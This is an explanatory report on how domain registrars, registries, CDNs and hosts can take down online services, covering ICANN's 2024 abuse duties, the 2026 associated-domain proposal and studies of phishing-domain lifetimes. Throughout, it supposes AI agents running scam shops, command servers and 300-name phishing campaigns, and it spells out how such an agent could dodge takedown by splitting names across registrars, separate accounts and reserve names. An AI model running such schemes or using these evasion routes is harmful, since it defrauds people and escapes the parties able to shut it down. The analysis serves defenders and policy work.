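# Domain registrars, hosting providers and content delivery networks as takedown points for AI agents

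## What a public internet service depends on, and who can switch off each part

In a takedown, a company withdraws something the public needs to reach an online service: its domain name, its server, or a relay between the two. Banks, police forces and security firms request takedowns against malware and against phishing pages, which trick visitors into giving up passwords or card numbers. The companies that receive these requests are private businesses with their own contracts and customers. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a shell or a payment account. It can use the same domain names and servers as a person, and how exposed it is to a takedown depends on which of them its work requires.

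No single body can shut down every part of a public internet service. The closest thing to a central body is ICANN, which accredits the companies that sell domain names and sets the contract rules for generic top-level domains such as .com, but has no authority beyond that. The *Report on an Interoperable Approach to Addressing Abuse Handling in the DNS* (2021), from ICANN's own Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC), puts the number of independent service providers in the hundreds of thousands and finds that no authority covers them all.

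### One visit to a fake shop

Suppose a buyer clicks on an advertisement for a fake boot shop with a .com name. To connect, the buyer's browser needs the numerical address of the shop's server, which it gets from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The browser's query goes to a resolver, a lookup server that the buyer's internet provider usually runs. If the resolver doesn't have the address in memory, it queries a series of other servers, a process that *how updating dns works* reproduces command by command for github.com. A root server returns the address of the .com servers. A .com server returns the name servers responsible for the shop's domain, and one of those returns the address of the shop's server.

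The .com step depends on two companies, the registry and the registrar. The registry runs the whole top-level domain. It keeps the master list of names and publishes the zone file, the working copy that the .com servers use to answer queries. The registrar sold the name to the shop's operator, entered it with the registry, and holds the operator's contact and account details. The domain's own name servers may belong to the registrar, the host or a separate DNS company.

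Registries and registrars can do only a few things to a domain name. *Effects of Actions at the DNS Level* (2020) describes five of them in a guide from the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, a policy forum on cross-border internet disputes.

| Action | Effect on the name | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Nobody can transfer, delete or edit the registration | The name still works |
| Hold | The name drops out of the zone file and stops resolving; the step is reversible | The server, which may still answer at its numerical address |
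| Redirect | The name points to different name servers, for instance those of a sinkhole, a defenders' server that logs which infected machines call in | The old server, minus the visitors who came by name |
| Transfer | Another registrar takes over the name | Whatever the new registrar chooses to allow |
| Delete | The registration ends | A name that anyone can later register again |

Placing a domain on hold, which suspends it, is the most common remedy and typically the most effective, according to *DNS Abuse RY Choice of Action* (2021), a guide for registries. The guide also notes that a hold disables the domain's email and that the site's content may remain on the server. *EPP Status Codes*, an ICANN guide for domain owners, explains that a registrar sets the code "clientHold" and a registry sets "serverHold", and that the registry's codes take precedence. Either code shows up in a public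 lookup of the domain. Deletion is slower and weaker, because a deleted name stays in a redemption period for 30 days, leaves the database about five days later, and then goes back on sale.

A hold takes effect quickly. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) found that the .com and .net zones update about every 60 seconds and those of other generic domains every 15 to 30 minutes. Caching delays the effect for some visitors. Every DNS answer has a lifetime, and a resolver that already holds an answer keeps serving it until that lifetime runs out (DNSimple, *How DNS Caching and TTL Affect Delegation and Record Changes*). Resolvers also store the record of which name servers are responsible for a domain, so they can keep asking the shop's own name servers for fresh answers after the registry has dropped the name. In the github.com example, the record that leads from the root to .com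 lasts 172,800 seconds, or two days. The hold blocks a buyer within minutes if their resolver has never looked up the shop, but a buyer whose resolver stored the details that morning may be able to reach it for much longer.

Deciding to act usually takes longer than acting. SSAC suggested 48 hours from the first report as a reasonable target, and 96 hours as the limit where a complaint has to pass through several companies. Seven of its members dissented, citing phishing research that puts the useful window for action at a few hours, and the many malware and botnet domains that are active for only a day (a botnet is a set of infected machines under one attacker's control). Registrars can move faster than SSAC's timetable. Over three months, Sommese and colleagues confirmed 42,358 domains that appeared and vanished between one daily snapshot of the zone files and the next, and more than half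 were gone within six hours. They think the most likely reason is that registrars spotted abuse or a suspicious payment. The study selected only domains that lasted less than a day, so it doesn't show how long an average malicious domain survives.

If the shop uses a content delivery network (CDN) such as Cloudflare, the address the buyer's browser receives belongs to the CDN. The CDN's machines accept the visit, fetch the page from the origin server, which hosts the shop, and pass it on. Because the CDN controls these machines, it can stop relaying pages almost immediately. The domain name and origin server still work, so the operator can point the name directly at the origin server or sign up with another CDN.

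A CDN can also hide which company hosts a domain, which SSAC notes adds steps for anyone trying to complain to the right company. The host stays hidden only as long as the CDN doesn't disclose it. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines "booters", websites that sell attacks which knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. Many booters use CDNs, partly to hide their hosting and partly because their competitors attack them. In one case that ended in an arrest in 2018, investigators started from the operator's Cloudflare service, which they linked to his Google account.

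A hosting provider usually owns the origin server and rents it out. If the provider suspends the customer's account or shuts the machine down, the shop can no longer be reached by its domain name or its IP address. The operator still has the domain registration and any copy of the files they kept, and can bring the shop back under the same domain name with a new server and one changed DNS record. SSAC points out that if the domain is gone but the server is still running, attaching a new domain name to it will probably restore the site.

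Vu and colleagues measured how often seized sites return. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks. US companies including Cloudflare and Namecheap helped suspend the names and redirect them to a police page. Over half of the sites came back, after a median of one day. A second wave in May 2023 took 13 domains, and all the booters affected returned, after a median of two days. Although the new domains closely resembled the old ones, they drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors, so the seizures did more to keep customers from finding the services than to stop operators from running them. The first wave cut attack volumes worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent, for about six weeks at most.

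A host depends on a network to reach the internet. Every server sits in an autonomous system, a network under one operator that announces its own block of internet addresses to neighbouring networks, which pass the announcement on. The operator can discard all traffic for a single address, and the larger networks that carry the operator's traffic can refuse all of it. Routers apply such changes within minutes. The server keeps running with its files intact, but it is cut off from most or all of the internet. If the cut covers the whole block, every other customer's server is cut off too. According to SSAC, significant portions of the internet may block an entire autonomous system when its abuse rate is high. Network-level blocking matters most with bulletproof hosts, which sell hosting on the promise that they will ignore complaints.

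### Who should act depends on how the abuser got the address

The fake shop is the simple case because its operator bought the name to cheat people. SSAC gives responsibility for dealing with such domains first to the registrar and then to the registry, while the web host is responsible for the content. ICANN's *Advisory* on its abuse rules for registrars gives an example: a five-day-old name with no website except a copy of a bank's login page. The registrar in the example puts the name on hold within two business days. A hold on a name this new harms hardly anyone else. The DNS Abuse Institute's *Compromised Sites and Malicious Registrations* recommends that the registrar also notify the customer, offer a way to dispute the decision, check the customer's other domains, and tell the web host. SSAC's dissenters objected to the fixed order, arguing that a registry can see patterns across many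 registrars and should be free to act first against names that criminals registered themselves.

A compromised domain is one that its owner registered honestly but an intruder later misused. A hold harms the victim by taking down the real website and the company's email along with the bad page. ICANN gives the example of a three-year-old car dealership franchise with a phishing page on a subdomain that appears to belong to a single franchisee. The registrar should notify the owner within three business days and set a deadline for removing the page. SSAC likewise turns first to the owner and the hosting provider, with the registrar helping mainly by supplying contact details.

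Website builders and similar platforms often give each customer a subdomain, which is an address formed by adding a name in front of the platform's own domain. Registrars and registries can act only on the registered domain. If a scammer's page is on a subdomain of a builder with a million customers, a hold on the builder's domain would take all million customers' sites offline. Only the platform can delete the scammer's page or close the account, so it is the company to approach.

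Some services have no domain name. Programs connect directly to a numerical address, so no registrar or registry is involved and ICANN's contracts don't apply. SSAC covers this case in one line of a table, under "other" services, which lists the relevant service provider first and then the internet provider the traffic comes from. For a rented server, these are the host and then the network that announces the address.

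### Grounds for acting

Most takedowns are based on contracts. A customer who registers a name for phishing has usually broken the registrar's terms, and for generic domains ICANN's contracts oblige the registrar to respond. SSAC describes terms of service as a limit on what a provider may do to its own customer. The dissenters thought this too generous, because providers write those terms themselves, and they cited GoDaddy, the largest registrar, which reserves the right to cancel registrations at its "sole and absolute discretion". Providers can also use such discretion against lawful sites. In July 2020 three Indian environmental groups lost their websites without explanation. *Stifling Speech Through DNS Infrastructure* (Shapiro, 2026) recounts that the groups had to investigate for themselves to learn that the .in registry had put their names on hold.

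Statutes add other routes. The EU's Digital Services Act sorts intermediaries by technical function, and the text published by the Council of the EU (2022) gives registries and registrars as examples of "mere conduit", CDNs of "caching" and web hosts of "hosting". VdA's *Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, lists extra obligations for hosting services alone, including notice and action, the duty to run a channel for reports of illegal content and to decide on them. Courts and authorities need a basis in other EU law or in national law to order a takedown, because the Act does not itself provide that power. Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, provides for powers to suspend domain names and IP addresses, and Nominet's *UK Crime and Policing Act* describes the .uk registry's talks with the Home Office on how to implement them. A UK government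 policy paper on the bill said that voluntary suspension works well at home and remains the first resort, but that the powers were needed because most registries and registrars are abroad and want a court order. Sanctions are blunter, because businesses under a government's jurisdiction must stop dealing with any person or company it names, whatever any particular website contains.

### What a scam site, a command server and an autonomous service need

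A scam site is a public page that takes money or credentials from its visitors. An AI agent that builds and runs one needs the same services as the boot shop. Strangers have to find the page and believe it, so it needs a plausible domain name or a subdomain on a platform they trust, a server to host it, and often a CDN. Every company in the chain above can disrupt the site.

A command server is the machine or account where malware or attacking agents get instructions and send results. Attackers register domains for these servers, and MITRE's *Domain Registration Takedown*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive techniques, lists this among the known misuses of domains. The name doesn't have to convince people, because only programs use it, but it lets the operator move to a new server by changing one DNS record. Malware that carries a fixed IP address loses contact when the host shuts that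 machine down. Some botnets generate long lists of domain names and try them in turn. ICANN considers the registry best placed to act in these cases, since the names may be spread over many registrars. A command server can also work without a domain, using a bare IP address or an ordinary account on someone else's messaging or storage service.

An autonomous service is a program that keeps itself running with no person managing it day to day, for instance by selling something and paying its own server bill. It needs a computer, access to an AI model and a means of payment. Whether it also needs a public address depends on its business. A service that sells through its own website needs one and is as exposed to takedown as any other online shop. One that trades on an exchange or takes jobs through a marketplace can work entirely through accounts on other companies' sites.

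A service that waits for visitors needs an address they can find, but a machine that starts a connection needs only the other side's address, because the replies travel back along the same connection. A home laptop, for example, can load pages all day even though nobody can look it up by name. An agent that makes only outgoing connections likewise doesn't need to register a domain or sign up with a CDN. It can still call a model, send mail through a webmail account, probe other people's systems, and check a shared document or chat channel every few minutes for new instructions.

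The domains in such an agent's traffic belong to large platforms, and a hold on one of them would cut off everyone else who uses that platform. The parties that can still act against the agent are the platforms, which can close its accounts; the company that supplies its model; and whoever provides its computer and internet connection. If the agent runs an openly downloadable model on hardware its operator owns, only the platforms and the connection provider remain.

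## ICANN's abuse duties for registrars and the 2026 proposal on associated domains

Since 5 April 2024, every registrar that sells generic domain names such as .com has had a contractual duty to act when someone uses one of its names for phishing, malware or a few related abuses. The duty is in section 3.18 of the Registrar Accreditation Agreement, the contract a company signs with ICANN before it can sell these names. It applies whether the customer is a person or an AI agent. But it applies to each name separately, so an operator with hundreds of phishing names may lose only the one that somebody reported. In August 2026 an ICANN working group proposed requiring registrars to check the operator's other names as well.

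### What the duty covers

ICANN's *Final Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) gives the contract's definition of DNS abuse: malware, botnets, phishing, pharming, and spam that delivers one of the other four. Pharming diverts people to a fake site even though they entered the right address.

Section 3.18.1 requires the registrar to investigate abuse reports promptly and respond to them appropriately. Once the registrar has "actionable evidence" that one of its domain names is being used for DNS abuse, Section 3.18.2 requires it to do what is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt that use. This usually means putting the domain on hold or, if the domain is compromised, pressing the owner to clean it up.

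The *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) comes from a working group of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN that makes policy for generic domains. It repeats ICANN's test for actionable evidence, which is that the information readily available to the registrar must be enough for it to reasonably determine that the abuse is happening. That information may come from an outsider's report or from the registrar's own monitoring. ICANN does not define "promptly" as a fixed number of days because it thinks any single deadline would be too long for some cases and too short for others.

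Much online crime falls outside the definition. If an agent runs the fake boot shop, takes payment and ships nothing, that is fraud, but it fits none of the five categories unless the shop also harvests card details or spreads malware. ICANN rejects complaints about website content, and its contracts don't cover copyright or country-code domains such as .uk and .in.

### Enforcement since 2024

ICANN enforces the duty by pressing registrars to comply, and it can withdraw a registrar's accreditation as a last resort. According to ICANN, it opened 192 investigations in the first six months, and its enforcement led to the suspension of more than 2,700 domain names.

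Most complaints do not lead to investigations. Between February 2025 and January 2026, ICANN (2026) received 6,405 complaints about phishing and sent registrars 199 first notices, or one for every 32 complaints. It closed 4,788 phishing complaints as invalid or unactionable. In over a third of those, the complainant hadn't shown that they had contacted the registrar or registry first. About nine per cent concerned country-code domains. In another third, the domain was already suspended, so the low number of notices is only partly a sign of weak enforcement.

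ICANN resolved 179 phishing cases with registrars over the same twelve months. The registrar suspended the name in 114 of these cases, and ICANN accepted that the registrar lacked actionable evidence in 46. A single case can involve many names. Only two phishing cases reached a formal breach notice, the public warning that comes before termination.

ICANN issued another breach notice in January 2026, to the Bulgarian registrar MainReg. Murphy (2026), in *Half of registrar's domains are abusive, ICANN says*, reported that MainReg had tripled in a year to about 30,000 names. ICANN's data showed that people had reported about 48 per cent of these names, or roughly 14,000, for phishing in November 2025. ICANN alleged that MainReg was unwilling to investigate abuse reports and gave it until 28 January to comply. ICANN had not terminated its accreditation by the start of September, and MainReg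 now publishes an *Abuse Handling and Reporting Policy* that cites section 3.18. ICANN's monthly table lists no breach notice for DNS abuse in January 2026, which suggests that ICANN recorded the case under another heading.

The case of Trustname, an Estonian registrar with fewer than 1,500 generic domain names, ended in termination. Trustname advertised itself as "bulletproof". Murphy (2026), in *“Bulletproof” registrar gets an ICANN bollocking*, quotes its promise never to act on a name merely because of a complaint. It wanted court orders from the United States, Estonia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

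ICANN made the registrar Trustname adopt a repair plan in February 2026. ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), dated 10 June, describes problems that continued after that. Trustname dismissed some abuse reports because the sender used a free email service. In another case, it confirmed that a customer had registered a domain name to distribute malware and that suspending the name would harm nobody else. It still waited three business days before suspending it and told the customer to be "fully ready for domain migration", which gave the customer time to move the name to another registrar.

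More notices followed on 26 June, 16 July and 26 August. The July notice concerned a name that Trustname confirmed as abusive on 11 July and suspended on 14 July, after repeated prompting. *“Bulletproof” registrar takes a bullet to the head* (Murphy, 2026) reports that ICANN ruled this was not prompt. ICANN terminated the contract on 27 August, effective 11 September. CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* reports that the median share of Trustname's names reported for phishing rose from about 0.7 per cent in January to about 10 per cent in August, while the company was supposedly fixing the problem.

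The accreditation ended almost seven months after the February plan, which is much longer than a phishing campaign lasts. ICANN moves a terminated registrar's names to other registrars, and any phishing names among them keep working until the new registrar acts. ICANN also rarely terminates a registrar over abuse. At least 19 registrars lost their accreditation between January and August 2026, mostly over unpaid fees, and Trustname was the only one to lose it for mishandling abuse.

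ICANN has started looking for offenders without waiting for complaints. Its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), an April presentation, describes a plan to find registrars and registries whose failures don't show up in complaints or audits.

### The proposal to check associated domains

Under the current contract, a registrar that finds one phishing domain doesn't have to check the other domains in the same account. The attacker can keep using each of them until someone reports it. Some registrars check anyway, using their own methods and standards.

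The GNSO Council, which manages policy work on generic domains, voted in December 2025 to start writing a rule. The working group began in March 2026 and published its Initial Report on 18 August. Under its main recommendation, a registrar with actionable evidence of DNS abuse on one name must carry out an "associated domain check". The working group chose the same evidence standard that already obliges the registrar to act on the reported name. Unsupported accusations and predictions that a name will be abused later don't meet it. Past abuse counts even if the name is no longer active, so an attacker can't avoid the check by taking the page down. Compromised domains don't trigger the check, because their accounts belong to the victims.

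The registrar must then carry out a "reasonable investigation" into whether associated domains are also being used for abuse. It has to review information it can reasonably access in its normal work, such as account records, its technical systems and the abuse reports it has received, but it doesn't have to create new data. If it sells through resellers, it can have the reseller do the checking but remains responsible for the result.

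To decide which names are associated, the registrar must consider the signals most likely to be useful, such as a shared account or customer, similar naming, the same name servers, and features of a campaign described in an outside report. The GNSO working group says that no single signal will settle every case. It warns that names can look linked only because their owners use the same reseller or the same privacy service, which replaces a customer's details with its own in public records. Registrars should use the least personal data necessary and consider the effect on the owners.

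The working group treats an association between domains only as a reason to investigate, and it keeps the investigation separate from any action, so the registrar has to assess the evidence before deciding what to do about an associated name. If it finds actionable evidence, its existing duty to stop the abuse applies to that name too.

Registrars would have to start and complete the check "promptly", again with no fixed deadline. They would also have to keep a written procedure and be able to show ICANN when they ran a check, what they reviewed, how many names they found and what they did. ICANN would review the policy after two years.

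The check covers only names in the registrar's own portfolio. A registrar doesn't have to ask other registrars about a customer or tell them what it finds.

### An agent with 300 phishing names

Suppose an AI agent registers 300 names that imitate a bank, all in one account at one registrar, and puts a fake login page on each. The bank finds one and sends the registrar a screenshot and the address. Under the present contract, the registrar must deal with that name but can ignore the other 299. Under the proposal, the same report would trigger a check, and the registrar could easily find the rest through the account. Because every name has a live copy of the bank's login page, the registrar could quickly gather enough evidence to suspend them all.

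The working group's draft could let some associated names stay active because it neither requires nor forbids a review of a whole portfolio. It says that checking a limited number of associated names may be enough in some cases, and that signs of a larger campaign can justify checking more. Three hundred names with copies of one bank's page would be a strong case for a full review, but a reluctant registrar could check only 20 and argue afterwards that this was proportionate.

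The other weak point is that the check may not cover names the agent hasn't used yet. If the agent has put pages on only 40 of the names and is holding 260 in reserve, the registrar has to investigate whether those 260 "are used for DNS Abuse", and they aren't yet. Elsewhere the working group says the check is meant to find names registered *for* abuse, which would include the reserve. The final wording should settle whether unused names count, because the narrower reading would benefit an agent that activates names only as it loses others. Until then, a registrar can still suspend the reserve under its own terms of service, if those are broad enough.

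If the agent spreads the 300 names evenly over six registrars, the bank's report reaches one registrar, which checks its own 50 names. The other 250 stay up until someone sends a valid report to each of the other five companies. The agent could also open a separate account for every name, with different contact details and payment cards. The registrar would then have to link the names through similar wording or shared name servers, which the agent can also vary.

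| How the agent holds the names | Valid reports needed under the present duty | Fewest valid reports needed under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 300 in one account | 300 | 1 |
| 50 in one account at each of six registrars | 300 | 6 |
| 300 unconnected accounts | 300 | Up to 300 |

The table assumes that registrars do only what the contract demands and review every associated name they find. Even in the six-registrar case, the proposal would save the bank a great deal of work. The last row is a harder case for the defender, but real attackers are often less careful. ICANN researchers found associated domains for 56.4 per cent of the malicious registrations they studied, according to CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations*. Inventing 300 customers is tedious for a human criminal. An agent could do much of that work, but it would still need 300 working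 email addresses or phone numbers, and enough means of payment that shared cards don't reveal the connection between the customers.

If all 300 names end in .com, the company that runs the .com registry can see all of them in its master list, but the proposal puts no duty on registries. ICANN's staff had considered a related problem with botnets that generate long lists of domain names. Police have to contact each registry separately because no central body passes the lists on. The staff recommended voluntary best practice for this problem for now. They also recommended a second binding policy, on limiting automated bulk registration by new customers, which would apply before an agent had its 300 names.

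### The arguments over how binding the rule should be

The Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), through which states advise ICANN, wants the proposed checks in force before ICANN's next round of top-level domains goes live. Its October 2026 communiqué also encouraged registrars to share information with each other, which was missing from the six-registrar case. *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*, from the German newsletter Domain Brief, notes that the communiqué contained no formal consensus advice to ICANN's board.

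The governments also want registrars to verify a customer's contact details before a new domain name starts working. Registrars now generally have 15 days to check the details and get the customer to confirm an email address or phone number, and a name can be used for phishing and disappear within that time.

In a March submission, the Business Constituency (2026), which represents business users, supported a mandatory check with a time limit. It argued that the duty should begin when the registrar confirms abuse, since raw reports can be incomplete or wrong. The working group adopted a similar threshold but no time limit. Some members had preferred a precise timetable, but most settled on the existing contract's wording, "promptly".

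Registrars are worried about the workload. webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026) pointed out that a large registrar with thousands of reports a month would have to review a whole account for each actionable complaint. Registrars also objected that nobody had defined a sufficient investigation, so they couldn't know in advance whether they had done enough. A checklist would give them that certainty, but it would reduce the flexibility they also want, hold a small registrar to the same steps as GoDaddy, and show attackers what to avoid. Under the draft, registrars would choose their own method and keep records, so ICANN could judge each check afterwards. Trustname's record suggests that the uncertainty may matter less to registrars acting in good faith than to those looking for excuses, but ICANN hasn't yet tested the standard on anyone.

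At least one registrar, EuroDNS, does not see the check as a burden. Its report on the March meeting, *ICANN 85 Mumbai*, calls the idea sensible. It gives the example of an account that holds phishing1.com, phishing2.org and 1phishing.icu, where checking the other names takes hardly any effort. EuroDNS wants careful boundaries for less clear cases.

The public comments were mostly about those boundaries. By 22 September, CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* found broad support for the proposal, along with repeated requests for limits on weak associations. Fatima Cambronero, who commented as an individual, wanted the rule to separate three kinds of evidence: what starts the check, what links another name to the original one, and what justifies action against that second name. The constituency for internet service providers backed the whole package but said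 circumstantial links shouldn't decide a case by themselves. It also asked ICANN to count false positives, appeals and reinstated names when reviewing the policy.

The only formal objection within the working group came from the At-Large Advisory Committee, which represents ordinary internet users. It objected to the guidance on safeguards and the plan for measuring results. The group reached full consensus on everything else.

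The proposal is not yet in force. The working group must consider the comments and send a final report to the GNSO Council, and ICANN's board must then approve it. ICANN At-Large's *At-Large Workspace on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1* (2026) lists September 2027 as the date for the final report, as of April. EuroDNS reported a plan to implement the policy by December 2027. Three months would be very little time for the Council and the board to approve the policy and for registrars to change their systems.

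### False reports and the lack of an appeal

An abuse report takes almost no effort to send. A company embarrassed by a news site could tell the site's registrar that it is a phishing page, attach a doctored screenshot, and hope that the registrar suspends the domain before checking the claim. The evidence requirement gives the site some protection, but the registrar is also under pressure to act quickly because ICANN can end its accreditation if it is too slow.

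Trustname used this problem in its marketing, describing itself as a registrar for businesses that "often face false or bad-faith abuse reports". ICANN's letters show that Trustname used this claim as cover for ignoring accurate reports, but the concern itself has some basis. ICANN accepted that the registrar lacked actionable evidence in 46 phishing cases, even though those complaints had passed ICANN's own screening. The figures don't show how many of those reports were malicious, how many were honest mistakes and how many just had too little evidence.

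Registrars can't easily filter out bad reports by looking at who sent them, so they have to read the evidence. When Trustname dismissed reports because they came from free email addresses, ICANN treated that as a breach, which was reasonable because many phishing victims use such addresses. An AI agent that can write convincing complaints in bulk would give registrars more work, and it could target any site its operator wanted offline.

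The associated domain check increases the harm an abuse report could do to an honest owner. If a charity has 20 domain names in one account and its registrar accepts forged evidence against one, the registrar must investigate the other 19. Under the working group's text, it couldn't treat the link between the names as proof on its own. An honest registrar would find nothing on the other names, but a hurried one might suspend the account. If the attacker instead breaks into the charity's site and plants a real phishing page, the evidence is genuine, but the name is compromised and shouldn't trigger a check. That protection depends on the registrar recognising the break-in.

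The Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group (NCSG), which represents civil society in the GNSO, raised this danger before the working group existed. In August 2025, NCSG (2025) warned that checks based on association could lead to disproportionate bulk suspensions, and asked that owners get notice and a real chance to respond. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, treats suspension as a possible means of censorship. Its April 2026 report, Shapiro's *Stifling Speech Through DNS Infrastructure*, is the source for the case of the three Indian environmental groups that lost their websites. A right of appeal in ICANN's contracts wouldn't have helped those groups, because .in is a country-code domain.

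There is currently no such right for generic domains. ICANN's contracts don't require a registry or registrar to offer an appeal when it suspends a name for abuse, and the companies see no need for the requirement. Domain Brief's *CENTR wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber* reports that CENTR, the association of European country-code registries, disagrees. It wants clear terms, transparent procedures and a right to object whenever a company suspends a name without a public authority's involvement. CENTR expects the question to get its own policy process, but by early November 2026 the GNSO Council had not decided to start one.

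## Measurements of malicious domains: how long they live and how they are linked

ICANN's contracts require registrars to act "promptly" but don't set a deadline in hours. Researchers have reported average lifetimes for malicious domains ranging from about an hour to more than eleven days. Both figures are counted from when a domain appears on a blocklist, a list of dangerous addresses that browsers, mail services and network operators use to block traffic. By then the domain has often existed for weeks.

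### Seventy minutes and eleven and a half days

The shorter figure comes from *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by ICANN. The researchers collected 534,000 phishing addresses that appeared on three blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. To limit the sample to names that criminals had bought for phishing, they removed link shorteners, platforms that hand out subdomains, and names registered more than 90 days before their listing. They checked each remaining name for up to a month, every few minutes at first and later every 12 hours, until it went on hold or stopped resolving. They excluded names that survived the month because these might be compromised domains. About 28,000 names remained, and the researchers could look up the registrar's prices and services for 14,474 of them, sold by 31 registrars. Names in this smaller group went down about an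 hour after listing on average: 70 minutes if the researchers had also reported them to the registrar, and 61 if they hadn't.

Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, studied a larger and less selective sample of 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024. They classed 66.1 per cent as malicious registrations and the rest as compromised. On average, a name last appeared in archived zone files 11.5 days after a blocklist detected it. For names that imitated a brand through a misspelling or similar trick, the figure was 23 days.

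The two averages are compatible because the studies timed different events in different samples. Nosyk and colleagues measured until the first hold or failed lookup, which they could time to within minutes for names that went down quickly. Lim and colleagues measured until the name left the zone files, which the archives copy once a day. A hold removes a name from the zone, so the two events often fall on the same day. But if a registry points the name at a sinkhole, or the web host deletes the page and nobody acts against the name, the site stops working while the name stays in the zone. The 11.5-day average can therefore overstate how long the phishing pages worked.

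The choice of sample probably matters more. Suppose that 97 out of 100 phishing names go down after 70 minutes and the other three last until their one-year registrations expire. The average is then about 11 days. Excluding those three, as Nosyk and colleagues' one-month limit would, lowers it to 70 minutes. A small group of neglected names can therefore produce an average of days even where most registrars act within hours.

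### Why reporting the names made no difference

Nosyk and colleagues also tested whether complaints speed up takedowns. They reported 768 of the phishing domains to 22 registrars through NetBeacon Reporter, a service that passes abuse reports to the right company. The reported domains lasted nine minutes longer on average than the unreported ones. The longest-lived domain in each group stayed up for 17 to 18 hours.

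The most likely explanation is that the registrars already knew about the names. Every name in the test was on a blocklist before the researchers reported it, and the researchers suggest that registrars subscribe to those lists or that other people were sending reports at the same time. An email adds nothing if the registrar's software already reads the blocklist and suspends names within minutes. Times varied much more between registrars than between reported and unreported names. Three of the notified registrars had median times of a few minutes, while another had a median of nearly four and a half hours.

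The result suggests that a defender who automates complaints about names already on the major blocklists will gain little. The test can't show how a complaint affects a name that isn't on any blocklist, such as one where a bank finds a new copy of its login page. It also can't show whether complaints make a reluctant registrar act at all, because the sample excluded names that stayed up for the whole month. If reporting had raised the share of names that registrars suspended from 80 to 95 per cent, the comparison would not have detected the increase.

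### The time before detection

Takedown times don't include the time before anyone notices the domain. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.52 million domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that runs many security scanners on a submitted address. At least five scanners had flagged each domain. The researchers classed a domain as compromised if it was at least three years old or among the 500,000 most popular sites, and they attributed the remaining 1,357,921 to attackers.

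Half of the attackers' domains with usable dates were more than 60 days old when VirusTotal first recorded them. Only 7.4 per cent were recorded within a day of registration and 29.9 per cent within a week, while a tenth took more than 403 days. Lim and colleagues found a shorter median, 16.3 days, for malicious phishing registrations. Detection time depends heavily on who is looking for the domains. The median was 1.4 days for names that targeted the US Postal Service and 440 days for those that targeted Microsoft.

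The dates don't show whether a name that is 60 days old at detection was used to steal passwords for two months or sat unused until the day before. If it was in use the whole time, most of the harm was done before any registrar could respond to a listing. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research in which 75 per cent of victims may have reached a phishing site before blocklists updated. If it sat unused, the attacker was holding names in reserve, like the agent with 260 unused names in the bank example.

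### How many sites are live at once

When malicious names appear at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the number live at any moment:

number live = names per day × average lifetime in days

*Associated Domain Analysis Using Public Data* (OCTO-044), published by ICANN's technology office in October 2026, covers young generic domains that were added to blocklists in the last week of September 2025. There were about 4,000 a day, according to *ICANN* (2026), an article by OSIR, a registrar that sells domain names to AI agents. The table combines that rate with the two average lifetimes, then raises the rate tenfold to represent attackers who use agents to register many more names. The table is an illustration, because the rate and the lifetimes come from different samples.

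| Names listed per day | Average time from listing to takedown | Listed names still live at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 70 minutes | About 194 |
| 4,000 | 11.5 days | 46,000 |
| 40,000 | 70 minutes | About 1,944 |
| 40,000 | 11.5 days | 460,000 |
| 40,000 | 7 minutes | About 194 |
| 40,000 | 27.6 hours | 46,000 |

After a tenfold rise, registrars and registries would have to act ten times as fast to keep the total from growing. Cutting 11.5 days to 27.6 hours looks achievable, since many registrars already do better, but cutting 70 minutes to seven would leave no time for a person to read the evidence. The work would also fall unevenly. Mashood and Nabeel found that four registrars (Gname, Dynadot, NameSilo and Namecheap) had sold 36 per cent of the attackers' domains. If those four took the same share of 40,000 names a day, each would have to deal with an average of about 3,600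 a day, or one every 24 seconds.

Even a seven-minute takedown wouldn't keep the total number of live sites from rising unless detection also became faster. The table counts only names that are already on a blocklist. If each name is also live for one day before its listing, that adds 4,000 live sites at the present rate and 40,000 at the higher one, far more than the 194 listed names awaiting takedown. Detection time would have to fall from a day to 2.4 hours to offset the tenfold rise.

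Tenfold is a deliberately high figure. Criminals already automate registration without AI agents. Mashood and Nabeel found one batch of 2,168 names registered through NameSilo in one day, and many batches had short machine-made names such as 10jfr.top and 10jgr.top. An agent still has to pay for each name. Phishing domains cost $4.71 on average, according to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025), so another 36,000 would cost about $170,000 a day unless the buyer used stolen cards. An agent would probably help more with work that simple scripts do badly, such as building varied and convincing pages.

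### What attracts abusers to a registrar

If registrars can't act against malicious domains fast enough, they can try to sell fewer names to criminals. Nosyk and colleagues tested which features are associated with more abuse. They fitted a regression to 1,066 combinations of registrar and top-level domain, such as NameSilo and .top, to estimate how the number of malicious names varies with each feature while the others stay constant.

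| Feature | Associated change in malicious names |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) for opening accounts or registering names | +401% |
| Free DNS service | +205% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Each dollar of discount | +49% |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | +30% |
| Each dollar off the registration price | +6.6% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |
| Email or phone checked before purchase | −70% |
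| Bank transfers accepted | −74% |
| Free security certificates | −81% |

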